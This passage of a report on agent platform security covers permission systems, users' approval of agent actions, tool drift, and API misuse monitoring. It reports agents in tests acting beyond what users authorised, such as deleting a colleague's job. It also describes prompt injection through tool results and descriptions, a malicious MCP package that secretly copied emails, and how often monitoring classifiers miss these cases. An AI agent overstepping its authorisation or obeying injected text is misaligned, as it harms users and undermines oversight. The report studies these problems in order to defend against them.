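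Progent also needs a model to write its rules while the agent works. *NOMOS* (2026) avoids this by turning an organisation's written policy into fixed checks beforehand. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, its agent, running on an open-weight model, completed 67.4% of the user's tasks while under attack, more than Progent's. Fixed checks work better for a bank, which knows in advance which payments it allows, than for a personal assistant that might get any request.

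These systems confine what an agent does, but none prevents a false answer. Progent does not cover attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, and a hostile record can still distort a summary under CaMeL. The user of the read-only mail assistant would therefore gain little from these systems.

### Users want their apps to work together

The obvious objection to strictly separating apps is that people connect several because they want to combine them. Wang and colleagues accept that OpenAI shared the conversation on purpose. A user can ask ChatGPT to compare the prices in her hotel app with the points in her rewards app. If the two apps were strictly separated, she would have to copy the numbers by hand. Many users will choose a less safe product if the safer one is that much more tedious.

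But combining apps often requires very little shared text. To put a flight in a calendar, the model must pass on only a date, two times and a flight number. Software can check that each has the right form, and none has room for an instruction to forward someone's mail. A dishonest flight app could still give the wrong date, but it could not take control of the calendar. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar scheme, in which developers declare what kind of data their app will share and the platform rejects anything else.

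Free text is harder to confine. A user who asks her agent to read reviews of ten hotels and book the best one wants strangers' words to influence a purchase, and no form can separate the influence she wants from the influence she doesn't. An operator could let apps share free text when the agent can only search and compare, but require checked fields when the next call would spend money or send a message. In the hotel example, the agent could read every review, but the booking tool would accept only a hotel from the list, the user's own dates and a price below her limit.

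## Does a user's approval protect the user?

Scopes and sandboxes don't settle some decisions, and platform operators usually leave those to the user. The user approves an app's access when connecting it, and an agent may ask for approval again before it sends a message or runs a command.

A user's approval can fail to protect her in two ways. She may approve a request without reading or understanding it, or she may read it carefully and approve a tool that its developer later changes. More attention would help with the first problem but not the second.

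### Android's installation screen

Before version 6.0, Android listed all of an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could either accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people used the list. Google did not review apps at the time, so users' protection depended heavily on the list.

Researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without mentioning that the study was about security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 observed users whose behaviour the researchers could count, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but ignored them, and ten had never noticed them. People tend to exaggerate their caution in surveys, but direct observation gave nearly the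 same figure.

Few people understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent answered three questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and more than half of the answers were at least partly right. But some mistakes were serious. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% of respondents knew that it allowed calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

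Three of the ten people who ignored the list said they used to read it. Around 90% of apps triggered a warning at the time, so a warning was a poor sign of danger. One participant had stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps asked for it.

The list did help a minority, as a fifth of the people in the observed group could describe canceling an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that these users could protect others by writing reviews. But malicious Chrome extensions have had near-perfect ratings, which is a reason to doubt that this would work.

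### Prompts at the moment of use

Since version 6.0, Android has asked for each sensitive permission when the app first needs it. A map app might ask for the user's location when she requests directions, and she can refuse and keep the app.

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 American users for six weeks and asked for their reasons right after they decided. The users accepted 84% of requests. They refused 23% of requests for the microphone and 10% of those for the calendar. One of their main reasons for accepting or refusing was whether the app should need the permission. That is the right thing to consider, and it suggests that the new timing of the requests helped.

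Immediately after granting a permission, users were comfortable with their decision 90% of the time. When asked at the end of the study about access that apps on their phones already had, they were not at all comfortable with 29% of it. Some of those apps were on the phones before the study, so the two figures don't measure how many people changed their minds, but they do suggest that many phones allow access their owners dislike. Users can withdraw a permission at any time, but in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of the users surveyed had never done so. They saw no reason to, didn't know how, or hadn't thought of it.

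Users' expectations and developers' explanations also affect whether users approve a request. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded the decisions of 1,719 people in ten countries and territories. They were more than twice as likely to refuse an unexpected request as an expected one. They refused 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation from the developer and 7.1% of those with one.

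The explanations may have informed users or merely reassured them. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which a significant share of developers' explanations were wrong, and a dishonest developer can easily write a convincing one. AI agents have the same weakness, because a tool's developer writes the name and description that a user may rely on when approving a call. An operator could reduce the risk by writing its own approval text, based on what the call can do.

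### Approval fatigue with agents

A phone app usually needs to ask for microphone access once, but a coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting a job. They may have rejected many of those because of quality rather than safety, but they must have read them. A plan appears once per job and describes something users care about, while a permission prompt interrupts them with a line of code.

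Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had used the mode that skips them or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Prompting too often can therefore protect users less than a few well-chosen prompts would.

### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

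Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a model that labels each proposed action as acceptable or not. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, where prompt injections usually arrive. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviews those flags. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide. A separate filter looks for injected instructions in tool results and warns the agent about them.

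To compare this with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

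Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The other figures below are calculated from Anthropic's counts.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers also did worse later in long sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over a session.

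Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product and published the result when it made auto mode the default, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer whose command could erase her company's database would probably read more carefully than someone paid to finish an exercise in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Better motivation would have to raise the human rate more than sixfold to close the gap.

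The study also used clearly dangerous commands and reports no false-alarm rate for that test. It provides little evidence about connectors, where the danger may lie in what a developer's server does after the user approves a call.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto may have given their agents different work.

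Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to test its models against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when those models ran with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of the auto mode result.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant questions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to install a second package that steals data. Installing packages is routine, and the harmful code would be inside one that neither the user nor the classifier had examined.

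### Requests that only the user can judge

The classifier did much worse in an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which it was easy to go slightly too far. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel her old job on a shared computer, where a colleague has a job with a similar name.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81%). The classifier never examined 51 of those 115, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check. For instance, the agent could remove a colleague's job by editing a list of jobs instead of running the command to cancel it. Of the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9%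 of the authorised ones.

These figures are consistent with the 89%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic planted obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since the independent test in April. That test included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

Anthropic itself found a similar weakness. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

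Software should therefore block dangerous actions no matter who requested them, because its checks don't weaken with repetition. The user should decide when the answer depends on something only she knows, such as which job is hers or whether she recognizes the person about to receive her invoices. A prompt that shows the recipient's address and appears only for new recipients is worth reading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

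Anthropic has moved further away from asking users routine questions. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Soldani reports that recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. A project's own settings file, which may come from a stranger, can't turn it on.

### Tools that change after approval

Drift is a change, after approval, in what an app, connector or tool does or is allowed to do. Honest developers cause drift whenever they add a feature, but it can also be used by a dishonest developer to get past both the reviewer and the user.

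The best-known malicious tool for agents is postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. In September 2025, Koi Research reported that a new version secretly sent a copy of every message to an address its developer controlled. Earlier versions had worked normally. A user who read each email before approving it would have seen the correct recipient and text, because the package added the extra copy after approval.

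Drift can also come from an outsider who takes over an honest developer's product. In December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, into approving access for a malicious app. The attacker used that access to publish an altered version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension, which browsers installed automatically, without any decision by their users. Cyberhaven removed the altered version after about a day.

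### How often connectors and servers change

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 (37%) changed. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools that could create, edit or delete it. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write data rose from 3 to 10, including 4 that ChatGPT classed as destructive.

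PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, and its headline of one change every nine minutes makes them sound more frequent than a user would find them. That rate comes to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or fewer than three per connector, and a few connectors account for many of them. The count also includes ordinary product development. Users may well want Dropbox's new tools, and the count doesn't show that any of the 931 changes was malicious. But someone who approved a connector because it could only read has good reason to want to be asked again when it can delete.

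The service that issues an access token can require the user's consent before it grants a wider scope. But the developer can add a new tool without requesting a wider scope if the first token already covers what the tool does. For example, a connector that asks for full access to a user's files and at first only searches them can later add a delete function.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these servers had rewritten their descriptions, which may be as harmless as correcting a typo.

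A smaller group of 370 servers is more worrying. Their registry entries kept the same names but began pointing to a different host, so an agent's requests could go to another computer. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover.

These figures leave out changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A developer could add a delete function without altering anything in the registry. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that a change of host require fresh consent. Until then, the user's software could record the host and the exact package she approved and warn her if either changes.

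### When to ask again

Asking users for approval after every change would bring back the fatigue that made their approval unreliable. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proposes asking only when an update gives the agent more authority.

Each tool has a schema, a formal description of the inputs it accepts. A new schema is backward compatible if every call that used to work still works. Checking for this helps show whether an update will break something, but a compatible update can still be dangerous.

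Desktop Commander is an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other input. Version 0.1.35 still accepted the old calls, but also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. If a user had allowed only certain commands after checking what they did in her usual shell, her rule would no longer determine what will run, because a different shell can interpret the same text differently.

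An update is compatible if the new schema accepts every call that the old one accepts. The test for whether the old approval can safely stand covers only the inputs that affect what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. As far as the schema shows, the approval can stand if the old schema already allowed every combination of values that the new one allows for those inputs.

In the Desktop Commander example, the update breaks no old calls, so A ⊆ B is true. But the only shell setting in a is "none given", while b also contains every shell name the agent might supply. The update therefore gives the agent new power, so b ⊆ a is false and the user should be asked to approve again. An update that makes an optional input compulsory breaks some old calls but gives the agent no new power, so the user's earlier approval can stand.

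By default, SchemaCaps treats every input as one that matters. Otherwise a developer could give a dangerous input a harmless name.

Ameur and colleagues applied several rules to 604 releases of 39 server packages, published over 21 months. The table shows how often each rule would require users to approve an existing tool again.

| Rule | Asks again when | New approvals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
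| Pin the whole definition | The description or the inputs change at all | 2,004 | 807 of the questions concern only a title or description |
| Pin the inputs | The accepted inputs change at all | 1,197 | Asks even when the tool can do less than before |
| Compatibility | Old calls might stop working | 617 | Silently accepts 412 changes that widen what an input allows |
| SchemaCaps | An input may allow something new | 645 | Ignores changes to the description |

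SchemaCaps generates only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule and catches all 412 widenings that the rule accepts. Many were minor, but Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 added or widened an input with real authority, such as the destination for data. The changes came disproportionately from a few servers, so that share could be very different elsewhere.

The drawback in the last row matters because a hostile developer can put a prompt injection in a tool's description. SchemaCaps keeps the number of questions low partly by leaving descriptions out. The operator could scan rewritten descriptions automatically and ask the user only about suspicious ones, although scanners miss some attacks and raise false alarms.

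Even 645 questions may be too many. The count leaves out 907 newly added tools, each of which would trigger a question under every rule. With those included, the total under SchemaCaps is 1,552 questions, or about 40 per package, which is roughly two a month for each server a person uses. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that users could still rubber-stamp their approvals, and they haven't tested the rule on users. In a company, an administrator could answer once for everybody.

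Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products in September 2026 and could determine what six of them did when an approved tool began accepting a wider range of inputs. None of the six asked the user to approve the tool again. The code editor VS Code, for instance, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval stays in force however the tool's inputs change. Browsers have required renewed approval in similar cases for years. When an update to an extension adds a permission that requires a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. This helps when an attacker needs more access, but an attacker who takes over an extension that already has broad permissions may not need any more.

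### Changed behaviour behind the same definition

None of these rules would have caught postmark-mcp if its tool kept the same name, description and inputs, because a developer can change what a tool does with an email without changing any of these.

Keeping a local package at a fixed version gives some protection, because the user's computer continues to run the code she approved, but the tool's answers can still change. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sent the same test requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks, with the package versions fixed, and 7 tools changed their answers. Three were weather tools with updated content. Three more changed their error messages after a reinstallation brought in a newer version of other software they relied on. The study found no evidence of malice. Fixing the package version can't prevent changes to a server that runs on the developer's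 own computers.

ProbeID checks a tool's behaviour directly. When someone first approves the tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs, or probes, and stores the answers. Before a later use, it repeats a secret random selection of the probes and blocks the tool if the answers differ too much. The selection must be secret because a hostile tool could otherwise answer those probes correctly and misbehave on everything else.

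With more probes, ProbeID can find rarer changes. If an altered tool gives a different answer to a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random probes reveal at least one difference is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a tool altered on one input in twenty, 32 probes give an 81% chance and 64 give 96%. For a tool altered on one input in a thousand, 512 probes give only about 40%. Detection is harder in practice because unaltered tools don't always give the same answer to the same input, so ProbeID may have to tolerate some variation.

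Chen and colleagues also tested ProbeID with an agent on 16 tasks, using tools they had altered to return wrong values. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose stored probes happened to miss the change. The benchmark scored every task as a success with or without ProbeID, so a user who judged the agent by whether it finished the job would not have noticed the wrong values.

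ProbeID compares only a tool's answers, and postmark-mcp could return the same confirmation whether or not it had also sent a secret copy of an email. Testing such a tool is also awkward because each probe would send a real email unless the tester had a separate test account. Someone who controlled that account's outgoing mail could check it for the extra copy. With a remote server, that check might fail because the developer could copy the text before sending any email.

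## Can platforms see what developers do after admission?

A model company can read the requests a developer sends to its model. It can't look inside the developer's servers, see which other companies the developer works with, or track data the developer sells. In the travel agency example, the platform operator can see a customer's question about a refund, but not whether the developer also sells burglars a list of people who will be away for two weeks.

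An operator can monitor its own traffic continuously and without anyone's help. It has to audit the developer's systems, records and contracts to learn what happens elsewhere. An audit needs the developer's cooperation and covers a few days in the year.

### An early proposal for monitoring

Before ChatGPT, companies sold access to AI models for narrower tasks, such as recognising faces or translating text. Customers could sign up with a few clicks, so the provider often knew little about how they planned to use the service. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposed that providers look for signs of misuse in each customer's usage.

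With face recognition, for example, a very high rate of requests or a large number of different faces might mean a customer is watching a whole population. Repeated searches for one face in pictures from many places might mean the customer is tracking someone. A customer who looks for both faces and placards in the same pictures might be screening people at a protest.

A provider can list such signs only for misuse it has thought of. To catch other misuse, Javadi and colleagues suggested comparing a customer's usage with its own past usage and with that of other customers. A shop that had used a model to count boxes and suddenly began identifying thousands of faces would stand out. Providers already count requests for billing, so they could make some of these comparisons with data they have.

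The researchers did not build or test such a system, and they stressed that an unusual pattern is only a reason to look closer, because an airport and a secret police force might produce similar numbers. A follow-up paper, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (Javadi, Norval and colleagues), identifies another risk, that customers will find ways around the monitoring.

Language models have far more uses than face recognition, so suspicious patterns are harder to list in advance. But requests to language models are written in words, so another model can review them.

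### How OpenAI screens API requests

OpenAI uses classifiers to sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, according to its *Safety checks*. If a developer's account repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the account loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks.

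An honest developer may have a user who misuses the model. A homework app with 50,000 students could lose access to its model because one of them keeps asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous. OpenAI therefore invites developers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stays the same across all of one end user's requests. OpenAI can then block that student and leave the app running.

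OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create each user's identifier by hashing a username or email address, which converts it into a string of characters that doesn't show the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can use a session number. Developers can also send identifiers through intermediaries. Vercel, which routes requests to several companies' models, lets developers send them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

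Identifiers help most when the developer is honest. OpenAI recommends them but doesn't require them, and a developer who wants to hide a busy customer can invent a new code for every request. Even an honest developer has to stop blocked users from opening another account. Because each developer assigns its own codes, the operator can't count on recognising someone who moves to a different product. A mistaken block is hard to correct because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier. At present it may block identifiers over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so the system covers only part of what a developer's users might do.

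### Misuse spread over many requests

A classifier that judges one request at a time can miss misuse that only becomes visible over weeks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Any one of them might look like just an odd question, so the attack is easier to recognize when the several hundred requests from the same account are viewed together.

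An abuser can also spread requests across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a resale network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If each sent 100 requests a day, no account would look unusually busy, but together they would send more than two million. The operator has to compare accounts to notice this, and it needs a record of what they sent.

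By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Some customers get approval for zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps prompts and answers out of these logs and doesn't store them for the developer's later use either. A milder option, modified abuse monitoring, removes the content from the logs but lets the developer use features that store data.

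Under zero retention, classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but OpenAI can't review past requests. If it learns in May that an account was part of a fraud, for example, it can't read what the account sent in April. The exception is an image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review under any of these arrangements. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies, so it relies most on the developer's supervision where it is least able to check it.

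### Monitoring and customers' confidentiality

Many customers have good reasons not to want their prompts kept. A law firm's requests may contain privileged documents, and a hospital's may contain diagnoses. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* acknowledges that some customers may not have the right to let Microsoft store and read such material.

In 2020, Javadi and colleagues described a legal obstacle to monitoring. European data protection law gives special protection to information such as health data, and they thought monitoring it would probably require the explicit consent of the people concerned. But a provider can't find those people, or know that the data is about health, without processing it first. They also warned that a provider might prefer to "play dumb", because under the EU rules of the time, knowing about illegal content could oblige it to act.

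The conflict sharpened in June 2026, when Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every model listed in its *Covered Models*, so far the Fable and Mythos models. By default, no employee can read this data. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log that the reviewer can't alter records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless it has been flagged or the law requires otherwise.

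In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems examine the content where the customer stores it. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected violation but not the words that triggered the alert. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described the move as a way to compete with Anthropic.

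Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an approach in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a moving window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, and alert the customer's staff. Anthropic developed this approach with more than 100 customers, including large banks. During the phased rollout, some eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their internal work.

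| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are kept | Who looks into an alert | Can it compare requests over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | At OpenAI, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere, apart from some flagged images | OpenAI, without the content | Not by content |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | With the customer | The customer; OpenAI sees type and severity | Yes |
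| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos by default | At Anthropic or the cloud company, at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Yes |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | With the customer, if it chooses | The customer | Yes |

Storing the records with the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose API key has been stolen wants to know, and its staff can tell an intruder from a colleague working late. It works less well when the customer is the abuser, because the alert would go to the abuser. OpenAI also gets a signal and can cut off the customer's access, but its staff must decide whether to do so without reading the evidence, and a wrongly accused developer has to hand over confidential material to show it did nothing wrong.

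The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS, in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), that such a design is feasible but hard to verify. He also argued that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. A large bank has staff to investigate, but a three-person software firm may not. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

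OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models and, where it needs to investigate severe risks, let staff read what the classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest firms but also gives a customer acting dishonestly time to leave.

### What the published cases reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of abuse they have stopped. Most are about people using the chat products, but some involve API customers. Anthropic (2025) describes a romance-scam bot that ran on AI models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait".

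The scammers probably worked from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. They bought social media adverts for an invented dating service, which led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent the men to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT handled some of the conversation and API software the rest. A "mentor" then pressed each victim to make larger and larger payments for a series of tasks.

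OpenAI banned one API customer and a cluster of ChatGPT accounts without disclosing how it had noticed them or how long they had been operating. It thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, and it could not confirm their figures.

Much of the most incriminating evidence came from the scammers' use of ChatGPT for office work. They used it to write daily reports estimating how much more money they could take from each victim, and one user described his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The API traffic alone would have been more ambiguous, since a flirtatious chatbot can be a legal product. A gang that kept such records in a spreadsheet instead would have been harder to identify.

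In the other case, the API customer was a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI companies' API keys while breaking into business software firms. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations and compromised a French retail chain. Anthropic disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards using what it learned, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

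Comparing a key's current use with its past use should reveal a theft, because the thief's requests replace the owner's usual ones. Even so, detection took three weeks in this case. A standard 30-day log would still have contained the thief's first requests when an investigator looked.

Operators also depend on tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating another Cambodian scam network, which used ChatGPT, after a lead from WhatsApp. People contacted by scammers can report them to the messaging service but may not know that an OpenAI model was involved.

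None of this gives a detection rate. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. Even a complete list of what it caught would not be enough, because the rate also depends on what it missed. *System Trust and Reporting* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. If every ban was correct, Anthropic caught about 91% of the accounts that broke the rules if there were 1.6 million of them, but only about 10% if there were 15 million. The total also mixes serious abuse with other violations, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

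An operator could measure the rate more directly by hiring testers to misuse the API in agreed ways, without telling the monitoring team which accounts are theirs. This would work for the kinds of misuse the testers think of, but it would reveal little about a developer who follows the rules on the API and sells customers' data from his own server.

### Google's audits of apps that read Gmail

Google faced this problem with Gmail. In July 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that employees at some outside firms had read the emails of users who had connected the firms' apps. Google had granted the access and the users had agreed to it, but few users would have expected a stranger to read their emails.

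That October, Google announced stricter rules, which took effect in January 2019. It classed the scopes that let an app read a mailbox as restricted, and reserved them for apps with a clear need, such as mail programs, backup services and some productivity tools. Developers could use the messages only for features that the user could see, and could not sell them or use them for advertising. Their employees could read a message only with the user's agreement, with a few exceptions such as investigating a security problem.

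Google can't observe any of this from its own servers, so it required developers whose apps sent restricted data through a server to pass a security assessment by an outside firm every year, at their own expense. Google initially told developers to expect the assessment to cost $15,000 to $75,000, or more for a complex app. Apps that kept the mail on the user's own device were exempt.

The cost was much harder for small apps to bear. An app with 1,000 customers who each paid $10 a year would have earned $10,000, less than the cheapest assessment. An app with 100,000 such customers could cover the same assessment with 15 cents from each. Some services gave up the access. IFTTT, which lets people link online services, dropped most of its Gmail functions in 2019. Google later moved to a shared industry standard with several levels of testing, which made the assessment much cheaper for many small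 apps.

An assessor can try to break into the app, check how the developer stores data and controls access to it, and confirm that the developer has a working way to delete a user's data. These checks mostly test whether the developer can stop outsiders from stealing users' messages, and are much weaker evidence that the developer is honest. An employee may copy the messages to another machine before or after the assessment, and a developer who sells data is unlikely to tell the assessor.

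The written limits on use still matter. Before 2019, a developer whose staff read users' mail could argue that the users had agreed. After that, Google could treat the same conduct as a violation if a journalist or former employee exposed it.

### Connectors that pass data to other AI services

Data sent to an AI connector may travel beyond its developer. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* covers all 487 connectors in Claude's directory when the study was done, about half the number listed in July 2026. PromptArmor judged that 189 of the 487 (39%) contained at least one tool that was highly likely to call another AI service.

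For example, Zoom's connector lets Claude search meeting recordings using queries in ordinary language. Zoom may pass a query, including anything confidential in it, to any of twelve outside companies that supply its AI features. The user probably doesn't know who these companies are, and Anthropic can't see which of them received the query.

PromptArmor states more firmly in its headline than in its text that the connectors call other AI services. It assessed how likely each tool was to do so but reported no observed traffic. It also sells monitoring for this risk. Counting by connector makes the practice look more widespread than it is, because a connector is counted even if only one of its tools is flagged. PromptArmor flagged only 386 of the 7,517 tools (5%), including one of the five in Zoom's connector.

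Such a transfer isn't necessarily misuse. Someone who asks the file-storage service Box to answer a question about a document presumably expects a model to read it, and Box may have a strict contract with that model's supplier. But the user's own data agreements don't automatically apply to other companies that receive the data. OpenAI warns that anything its models send to an MCP server falls under that server's retention policy. A law firm could negotiate zero retention with OpenAI, connect one research tool, and still have its clients' names stored for years by a company it has never heard of.

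### Could operators audit high-risk connectors?

An operator could apply Google's approach to connectors that read whole mailboxes, company files or medical records. If a tenth of the more than 950 connectors in Claude's directory fell into that group, there would be about 95 assessments a year. At Google's original minimum price, developers would pay a total of about $1.4 million, and some could not afford their share. The operator could pay for small developers, or exempt those that accept narrower scopes or whose software keeps the data on the user's machine.

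Onward transfers to AI services would be among the easier things to check. A developer that uses another firm's model has a contract, invoices and network settings that let its servers connect to that firm's, so an assessor with access to these records could compare them with what the developer has told users. A secret sale of data leaves fewer traces, but the operator could test for one by connecting an account full of invented contacts, each with its own email address, and watching for emails from strangers to those addresses. This would reveal a developer who sold the addresses to spammers, but not one who used the messages to train a model.

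The operator needs a contractual right to inspect anything on a developer's side. A developer can still refuse an audit and accept a ban, as myPersonality's developer did, so a useful clause would impose duties that apply before any dispute. It could require the developer to keep a current list of every company that receives users' data, give notice before adding one, and obtain the same audit right from each of them. It could also require a stated purpose for each type of data, as Facebook's yearly certification does.

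A yearly assessment suits connectors less well than it suited mail apps, because connectors change so often that an assessor's findings could be out of date by the next month. The operator could ask for a new assessment when a connector gains a tool that writes or deletes data, or when its developer adds a company to the list of recipients. The operator can detect a new tool itself, but it has to rely on the developer to report a new recipient.

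## What does cutting off a developer achieve?

A platform operator can revoke a developer's access for breaking the platform's rules or refusing an audit. If the operator behind the travel agency's assistant cancels the developer's API key, the assistant can't answer the next customer. But the developer still has the booking records and past conversations on its own server, and it may be able to connect the assistant to another company's model the same afternoon.

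### What an operator can withdraw

| Item | Who can withdraw it | How soon it works | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The platform operator or the developer | Usually within minutes | Everything the model has already written, and any other keys the developer has |
| Developer account | The platform operator | As fast, for all the developer's keys and products at once | The developer's own software and data |
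| Store listing | The store | At once for new users | Copies and connections that users already have |
| Installed copy | The user, or the store if it has a remote off switch | When the user acts or the device next contacts the store | Data the copy has already sent |
| Access token | The service that issued it, often at the request of the user or developer | At once if the service looks up each token; otherwise when the token expires | Data already downloaded, and any passwords in it |

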